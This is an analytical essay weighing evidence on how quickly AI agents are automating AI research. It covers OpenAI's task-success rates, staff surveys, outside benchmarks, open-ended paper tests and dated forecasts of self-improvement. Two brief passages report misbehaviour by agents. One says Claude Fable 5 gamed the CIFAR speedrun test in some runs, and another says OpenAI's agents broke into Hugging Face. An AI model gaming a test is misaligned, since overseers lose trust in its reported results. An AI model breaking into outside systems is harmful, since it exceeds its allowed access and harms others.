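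People disagree about how much of AI research an agent would have to master. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argues that much of this research is software engineering, so substantial automation could come soon. The essay allows that automation might only bring faster progress of the familiar kind, which might matter less than many in the industry believe.

### OpenAI's measurements

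OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November 18, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

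OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its previous goal on time. That goal was an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The November figures fit the 2028 target well. If the log-odds of success keep rising at the same rate, agents will complete 90% of both the shorter and the longer tasks by about early 2028. This projection deserves little weight, because each trend rests on two data points. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which would explain part of the rise. Even an agent that reliably did a day's work on request would not be a researcher, because someone would still have to decide which work was worth doing.

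People still make most of the decisions. In the September data, planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks succeeded, so the success rates may be too high.

OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), they credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another had an idea that worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training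 and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

### How much faster is OpenAI's research?

In OpenAI's staff survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's people to keep its coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Someone who would rather lose 40% of a team's people than its agents values the agents at least as much as growing the team from 60 people to 100, a factor of about 1.7 (1 / 0.6). The answer about computing power gives about 1.4 (1 / 0.7). These rough estimates rest on opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they are in the same range as METR's estimate that AI speeds up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and far below ten.

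More worryingly, Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers surveyed would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. This comparison closely resembles OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which GPT-6 Astra had not reached in September. The newest internal model may be stronger than Astra, and a preference doesn't measure output, but the survey suggests that OpenAI's models are at least close to the threshold.

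So far, agents' research work seems to have had only a modest effect on how fast models improve. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year. If the two are comparable, progress is about 17% faster, even though the time agents spend working for each OpenAI researcher grew elevenfold between May and October.

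The index may not yet reflect agents' recent work. METR (2026) points out that capability trends show acceleration only after a new model exists, so work that agents did in October may not affect the index until 2027. METR also warns that public accounts of AI's contributions to research report successes more often than failures.

### Tests by outsiders

*Post-training* turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one powerful graphics processor to do this on their own. The best agent's models scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions the models' developers had tuned. But the developers had no ten-hour limit, and the results date from March 2026, before the current leading agents came out.

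Later models have done well on narrower engineering problems. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, agents tried to shorten the training of a small image-recognition model without making it less accurate. Claude Fable 5 beat the record of 1.98 seconds by 7.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on it. In some runs Fable 5 gamed the test, so an agent optimising a number may not be doing the research that people want. Fable 5 also wrote graphics-processor code that ran 18.7 times as fast as an optimised baseline, compared with 14.4 times for Opus 4.8. Clark cites this result as an early sign of self-improvement.

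Each of these tasks gives the agent a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do research without such a target. They gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

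They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. They had also proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after small, weak experiments. In one run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

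The agents' AI reviewers had noticed many of the same flaws. They never recommended acceptance across 15 rounds of revision, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such a reviewer could help train better researchers if it can distinguish good work from bad. They can't determine this from the two papers, because both were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

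Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. A second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, failed in similar ways, so the choice of model and harness probably doesn't explain the result. Both models are now several releases old.

### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a program can check success, and on open-ended ones. All three also worked on the test of the two papers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take self-improvement seriously, but they think most forecasts of self-improvement rest on the wrong model of progress.

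There is good evidence for this gap. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 research agents that chose their own hypotheses and worked for 12 weeks. In blind comparisons, their studies scored higher than human preprints for rigour and clarity, but only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

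The evidence that the gap is *growing* is weaker, because few open-ended tests have results from more than one date. Epoch AI's tests of its own staff's work suggest that agents are improving at open-ended work too, though the tasks changed between tests. OpenAI's scores also weren't consistently higher on work that is easier to check. Agents did worst at writing serving code, which people can test by running it, and fairly well at communication, which is much harder to check.

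Lee, in *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, gives another reason to expect a delay. Human scientists constantly form new hunches as they work, but a model's weights stop changing when training ends, so the model can't learn from its experiments in the same way. Lee thinks fixing this may require a new model design, or at least an overhaul of today's agents.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests part of this claim. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five related jobs, and the agent must pass each job to reach the next. The best agent passed 47.7% of the jobs and completed 23.3% of the tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each job it reached would do about the same, passing 46% of all the jobs and completing 24% of the tasks. If the jobs within a task are about equally hard, the best agent wasn't getting much better with experience, but if later jobs are harder,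 it may have been learning.

### Does slow adoption also slow harm?

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly AI affects society. They give the example of drug discovery, where AI may find promising drugs quickly but clinical trials still take years. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that bottlenecks delay AI's effects, "both good and bad", and expects the large changes to take decades.

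The argument about slow adoption works well for benefits that need many people to cooperate. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can rely on AI, but someone attacking its network doesn't. Slow adoption can even help the attacker if the hospital is also slow to fix its software or use AI to defend itself.

Loss of control inside an AI company doesn't depend on how quickly the rest of society adopts AI either, because AI companies adopt their own products very quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without hospitals or banks having to change anything first.

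Slow adoption delays harms that depend on access or physical work. An AI system can't misuse a power grid it hasn't been given control of, and making a pathogen still takes a laboratory, materials and time. Narayanan's "good and bad" is therefore right about some dangers but doubtful for cyberattacks and sabotage inside AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues don't rely on slow adoption for safety. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

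Companies can also slow down on purpose. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked AI companies to do so voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI's experience shows how hard a partial slowdown is. In the week after it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed.

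### Forecasts with dates

| Source | Forecast or target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI "more capable than everyone" | Perhaps 2027 or 2028 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Anson Ho of Epoch AI | AI no longer fails all of Ho's work tasks | By the end of the decade |
| Lee, 2026 | An AI scientist that sets off rapid self-improvement | "A while", with no year |
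| Narayanan, 2026 | AI transforms the economy and society | Over decades |

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they are about different events. OpenAI could have its automated researcher in 2028 and the economy could still take decades to change. But Lee and OpenAI disagree about the same event. OpenAI's date is a target, and a company has commercial reasons to choose an early date, although OpenAI did meet its previous target by its own measurements.

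Forecasters have revised their timelines in both directions. In 2025, after GPT-5 came out, Redwood Research lowered its probability of early, full automation of AI research. In 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that a time-horizon forecast made weeks earlier had been too low. By October, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* that timelines to self-improvement "keep shrinking". A few months earlier, Anthropic had warned that self-improvement might be closer than many believe, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

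Redwood Research and Cotra made their revisions in response to measurements of the length of task that agents can handle, mostly in software. Scores for freelance projects and office work had little influence. This makes sense if the danger comes through AI research, which involves much more coding than tasks like drawing floor plans.

Short-range forecasts have a mixed record too. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiment, they surveyed 12 collaborators. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the agents would produce an acceptable paper, and ten expected them to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't. Both answers held up reasonably well. But the collaborators underestimated the agents at engineering, the part of research that agents had been improving at fastest. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't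 fix, and this didn't happen.

### What the benchmark designers expect

The work benchmarks' designers have mostly avoided giving dates. Sun and colleagues built Agents' Last Exam to check other people's predictions. Sehwag advised against expecting a rapid jump in Remote Labor Index scores, but the Center for AI Safety now treats their rise as a direct measure of how quickly AI is automating remote work. The Center doesn't predict when that work will be fully automated.

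Hong and colleagues expect agents to meet the standard for Epoch AI employees on one task after another, and people to hand over each task when agents can do it that well. They expect AI's economic impact to grow considerably as a result. None of these designers cites low scores as a reason to think agents will stay weak for years.

### Results that would count for each side

Some future results would be much more informative than another rise on a freelance benchmark:

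| Evidence | Danger may come sooner if | Danger may come later if |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats of the test by Kirgis and colleagues with newer models | The original authors accept an agent's paper | Newer agents fail in the same ways |
| OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks | Success passes 50% in early 2027, on tasks as hard as before | Success stalls, or rises only because staff delegate easier tasks |
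| Origin of the core ideas in new models | Researchers in most areas credit agents | People still supply nearly all of them |
| Capability indexes | Gains climb well above 16 points a year | Gains stay near 14 to 16 points through 2027, despite far more work by agents |
| Tests of learning from experience | Agents do better on later jobs because of earlier ones | Practice still makes little difference |

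Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One accepted paper would not prove that agents can run a research programme, but it would remove the clearest evidence that they can't do open-ended research. Another rejection would be stronger evidence that they lack the ability if they had used their whole budget and tried several approaches, because stopping early would not explain the failure.

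On the work benchmarks, high scores would weaken the sceptic's case more than low scores would strengthen it. If an agent passes half of the Remote Labor Index in early 2027, premise 3 will be false for freelance work. If scores stall instead, the sceptic's case will be only slightly stronger, because a company could still be automating its research with the same models.
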